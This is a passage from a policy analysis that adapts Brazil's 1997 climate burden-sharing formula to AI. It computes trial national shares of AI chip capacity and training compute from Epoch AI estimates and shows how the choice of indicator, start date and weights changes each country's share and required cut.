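The term "risks" is broad enough to include research on how much each country contributes to them. The panel could, for example, summarise published estimates of where developers train models and compare the methods. But its mandate is to assess existing research, and there is very little on national contributions to AI risk. University groups would have to do the calculations first, as MATCH's members did for climate. The mandate also excludes military uses, so the panel could not supply the missing data on secret defence programmes.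 It also cannot make governments or companies hand over data.

The panel also could not turn a share into a duty, because that would be prescriptive, so governments would have to do it. The panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to all member states, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The forum's next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its chairs are expected to seek common understandings on priority areas, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The article warns that including every country gives the forum its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum all of them will accept.

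The General Assembly has an advantage over the climate talks in that it can vote. A majority could ask the panel to review methods for estimating national contributions even if the leading AI states objected, and 130 countries would have been enough to pass Brazil's request in 2013. But a majority could not make those states supply their data or accept the result. A first request would therefore be more likely to produce something useful if it asked the panel to compare methods without ranking countries and specified which decision the comparison would inform.

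## A trial calculation of national shares for AI

Public data allow a rough calculation of national shares for AI, although no government or international body has published one. Most of the data come from Epoch AI, which estimates where AI chips go and how much compute developers use to train their models. The shares of training compute and the national breakdowns below are calculated from those estimates, which Epoch AI compiled for research, not for dividing treaty duties.

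The calculation follows Brazil's 1997 method as closely as the data allow:

1. Choose an indicator. Brazil used warming. The AI data offer two candidates: the computing power of a country's chips, and the operations its developers have used to train models.
2. Choose a start date.
3. Assign each chip or model to a state, either by where the hardware stands or by where its owner or developer is based.
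4. Choose weights. Brazil gave each tonne of gas less weight as it decayed. For AI, the calculation assumes that nothing fades.
5. Add up each state's contributions and divide by the total. This gives its responsibility share.
6. Divide that share by the state's share of current additions, then multiply by the collective cut. This gives the national cut.

### Where the chips are

About 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate relies on customs records, which work well because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

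China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of their computing power, so its share depends heavily on the unit used. The difference has been attributed to weaker chips and export controls. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains the usual unit, the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's maximum rate of operations with that of Nvidia's H100. A Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. Because the unit uses rated maximums, it does not measure how much work the chips do.

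Older estimates gave China a larger share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the United States at about 75% of the computing power in its data and China at 15%. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) repeats those figures and adds 5% for the European Union. Its chart for October 2025 shows 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries. These add up to about 1.4 million, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million. So the older shares are probably based on less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power, which makes the customs estimate a better starting point.

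China's figure is still uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese part of Epoch AI's cluster data as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, since Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total.

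That implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents in China, of which 1.3 million were imported or made legally. Against a world total of 17.1 million, China's share would be about 8% without smuggled chips and 12% with them. Across the full range of smuggling estimates, it would be 9% to 17%. Even the official trade records are inconsistent. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

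Governments also have their own estimates. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, put the American share of global computing power at about 60% in 2025 and predicted 80% by 2028, according to IANS's *US to hold 80 pc of global computing power* (2026). He may have meant all computing, not only AI. Governments can boast of a high share now, but they would all prefer a low figure under a treaty that assigned duties in proportion to it.

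### Whose chips they are

Assigning chips to their owner's home country barely changes the American total. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and other American companies held some of the rest. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* derives a Chinese share of about 11% from the same ownership data, measured by the electrical power the chips use and excluding smuggled chips.

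The difference is much larger for smaller states. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) link Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain through companies based there, but to only one through activity on its territory. They link Vietnam to one position through its companies and four through activity on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of connection proves that the government has control.

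A planned campus in Abu Dhabi could make location matter more. The Emirati company G42 is due to build it and operate it with several American companies. Epoch AI very roughly estimates its eventual size at 20 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Stanford HAI's estimate of the world total, although the world total will be far larger by the time the campus is complete. Counting by location would assign the whole campus to the United Arab Emirates, while the national shares when counting by owner would depend on the contracts.

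Epoch AI's ownership data also assign rented chips to the cloud company rather than to the developer using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, but this does not affect national shares when the cloud company is also American. If a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia from an American company, however, China, Malaysia and the United States could each say that the compute belongs to one of the others.

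### Who trained the models

For training compute, Epoch AI has identified 33 models, released or announced by mid-2025, that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. It gives a figure for 25 of them. In units of 10^25 operations, the totals by the developer's home country are:

- United States: 111.5
- China: 8.4
- France: 3.2
- Saudi Arabia: 1.1

The sum is 124.2, so the American share is 111.5 ÷ 124.2, or 89.8%. China's is 6.8%, France's 2.6% and Saudi Arabia's 0.9%.

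American companies developed all eight of the models without a figure, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Assigning each model the minimum of one unit would raise the American share to 90.4%, and assigning each five units would raise it to 92.3%.

The individual estimates are rough. When developers do not publish enough information, Epoch AI often infers training compute from a model's test scores. It tested this approach on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. One large model can also make up much of the total. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, accounts for 46 units, or 37% of the compute on the list. Without it, the American share would be 84% and China's 11%.

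The list is also out of date, since it stops in mid-2025. If training compute has continued to grow fourfold a year, the models on the list account for only one-eighth of the cumulative total to the end of 2026. Newer data suggest that the same two countries still lead. Poleg finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's wider database of notable models as of August 2026. When a model has developers in several countries, Poleg divides its compute equally among them. This method is simple, but nothing suggests that partners usually contribute equal amounts.

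### Shares under different choices

The table applies each choice to the data above. The last column labels the assumed weights, none of which comes from a measurement of risk.

| Choice | What counts | United States | China | Others | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, by location | Computing power added since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% | Assumption: old and new chips count equally |
| Capacity, late start | Computing power added in the first half of 2026 | 78% | No separate figure | 22%, including China | Assumption: all chips count by rated computing power |
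| Capacity, by owner's home country | Chips held at the end of 2025 | At least 71% | About 11%, by power use | The remainder | Assumption: rented chips count for their owner |
| Training compute, early start | 25 models from 2023 to mid-2025 | 89.8% | 6.8% | France 2.6%, Saudi Arabia 0.9% | Assumption: every operation has a weight of 1 |
| Training compute, late start | The 7 of those models announced in 2025 | 98.7% | 1.3% | None | Assumption: every operation has a weight of 1 |
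| Google's models shared with Britain | The same 25 models | 87.1% | 6.8% | United Kingdom 2.7%, France 2.6%, Saudi Arabia 0.9% | Assumption: half to each country |
| Extra weight for open models | The same 25 models | 83.7% | 4.3% | France 11.4%, Saudi Arabia 0.6% | Assumption: open-weight models have a weight of 10 |
| Extra weight, with smaller Chinese models | The 25 models and three more | 78.8% | 9.9% | France 10.8%, Saudi Arabia 0.5% | Assumption: open-weight models have a weight of 10 |
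| Number of models | Each known large-scale model once | Over half | About a quarter | The remainder | Assumption: every model has a weight of 1 |

In the calculations based on computing capacity or training compute, the choice of indicator affects the United States' share the most. Switching from capacity to training compute raises that share by 18 percentage points, while changing the start date raises it by 6 points under capacity and 9 under training compute. The indicators differ this much partly because many countries have AI chips but very few have companies that train the largest models.

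Counting models instead of operations has an even larger effect. By Epoch AI's count, American developers produced just over half of known large-scale models and Chinese developers a quarter. The European Union had 45 and the United Kingdom 42. China's share of models is nearly four times its share of training compute, because a count of models does not reflect how much bigger the largest American ones are. The count also includes many smaller models that are not on the list of 25.

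The start date affects the shares of training compute more than the earlier growth calculation would suggest, because models from before 2025 still make up a third of a list that ends in mid-2025. If growth has continued at fourfold a year, they would make up only about 4% of a total that runs to the end of 2026. The fall in China's share from 6.8% to 1.3% depends on a single entry, Huawei's Pangu Ultra, which is the only Chinese model from 2025 with a figure on the list.

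### Extra weight for open models

Three of the 25 models had open weights by mid-2025: Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Mistral Large 2, which the French company Mistral released for research use. Counting these models ten times raises France's share from 2.6% to 11.4%, although its compute is unchanged. China's share falls because none of its four models on the list counts as open.

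That result is misleading, because Chinese developers had released capable open models that took less than 10^25 operations to train. Epoch AI gives figures for three of them: Qwen-2, Qwen-2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V2. Together they used only 1.2 units, but with the extra weight they more than double China's share, from 4.3% to 9.9%. The choice of threshold can therefore change national shares substantially when some operations count ten times as much as others, even if it has little effect when all count equally.

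If only open models counted, the three original ones and the three smaller Chinese ones would give the United States 63%, France 24% and China 13%. A current list would probably give China considerably more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cyber tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which performed as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

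That short delay is a reason to give open models some extra weight, but it does not justify choosing a weight of 10 rather than 3 or 30.

### Two states with equal compute

The last step of Brazil's method turns shares into cuts. Suppose that two invented states each use one unit of compute this year. State A's compute has grown threefold a year for a long time, and state B's has grown sixfold. With steady growth by a factor of g, a state's running total is g ÷ (g − 1) times this year's amount:

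- State A: 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 units
- State B: 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 units

Together they have used 2.7 units, so A's share is 1.5 ÷ 2.7, or 55.6%, and B's is 44.4%. Each has half of this year's compute. For a collective cut of 20%, the national cuts are:

- State A: 20% × (55.6 ÷ 50) = 22.2%
- State B: 20% × (44.4 ÷ 50) = 17.8%

A has to cut a quarter more than B. In Brazil's illustration, the same collective target required the United Kingdom to cut by 66% and Japan by 8.8%, a ratio of 7.5 to 1.

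The gap is smaller for AI because, when growth is fast, earlier years add little to the total. All previous years contribute only half a unit to A's running total and a fifth of a unit to B's. B has grown twice as fast as A, but both totals consist mostly of this year's compute, which is the same for each. When growth is slow, earlier years make up nearly all of the total, so a small difference in growth rates produces a large difference in totals. The next table repeats the calculation for other pairs of states, where both states in a pair have equal compute or emissions this year.

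| Yearly growth of A and B | Running totals, in units | A's share | Cut for A | Cut for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 101 and 21 | 82.8% | 33.1% | 6.9% |
| 30% and 60% | 4.3 and 2.7 | 61.9% | 24.8% | 15.2% |
| 2.5-fold and 3.3-fold | 1.7 and 1.4 | 53.7% | 21.5% | 18.5% |
| Threefold and sixfold | 1.5 and 1.2 | 55.6% | 22.2% | 17.8% |

The third pair uses real growth rates, but for the world rather than for two states. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Juniewicz and You (2026) find that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

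Counting past compute would again give the states different cuts if one state's use stopped growing. Suppose that A keeps using one unit a year for the next two years, while B keeps growing sixfold a year and uses 6 units and then 36. A's running total is then 3.5 units and B's is 43.2. A has 7.5% of the accumulated compute but only 2.7% of the current year's, so its cut is 20% × (7.5 ÷ 2.7), or about 55%. B's cut is 19%. After only two years, A is in much the same position as the United Kingdom in Brazil's illustration.

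### The formula applied to the United States

With the real capacity figures, the United States would, surprisingly, make a smaller percentage cut than all other countries combined. It has 72% of the computing power added since 2022 but 78% of what countries added in the first half of 2026. If a treaty required a 20% cut in new capacity, the United States would have to cut its own by 20% × (72 ÷ 78), or 18.5%. All other countries together, including China, would have to cut theirs by 20% × (28 ÷ 22), or 25.5%.

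The United States would still make 72% of the total reduction, because it adds far more capacity than any other country, but under a flat rate it would make 78%. In 1997 developing countries could expect a formula based on history to put more of the burden on the countries that had industrialised first. For AI, at least on these figures, counting history would reduce the leader's burden, because its lead is still growing. The United States would no longer benefit from counting history if its share of new capacity fell below 72%.

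The same method fails when applied to the list of models. If the models announced in 2025 represent current training, the United States would have to cut by 18.2% and China by 101%. The cuts for France and Saudi Arabia cannot be calculated, because neither has a model from that year on the list and the formula would divide by zero. These figures are a poor guide to the countries' real programmes because the list is short and its threshold high, so a single release can change a country's share severalfold. Averaging current training over several years would make the result more stable, but the formula would respond more slowly to a newcomer.

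### Shares of compute are not shares of risk

None of these calculations shows that a state with 72% of the computing power creates 72% of the risk. Much of that power has little to do with the most advanced models. Google and Meta use some of their chips to choose advertisements and recommend posts, and Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories. A share of capacity therefore counts a data centre that runs a shopping service the same as one that trains a frontier model.

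Training compute excludes most of that ordinary use, but it is still only a proxy for danger. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took about three times as many operations to train as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but this does not show that Grok-3 created three times the danger.

Better compute data would narrow the range of national shares but would not measure how much danger an operation creates in each country. The United States has 88% of the combined computing capacity of the United States and China. If an operation in China were three times as dangerous as one in the United States, the American share of the two countries' risk would be 71%. If it were half as dangerous, the American share would be 94%.
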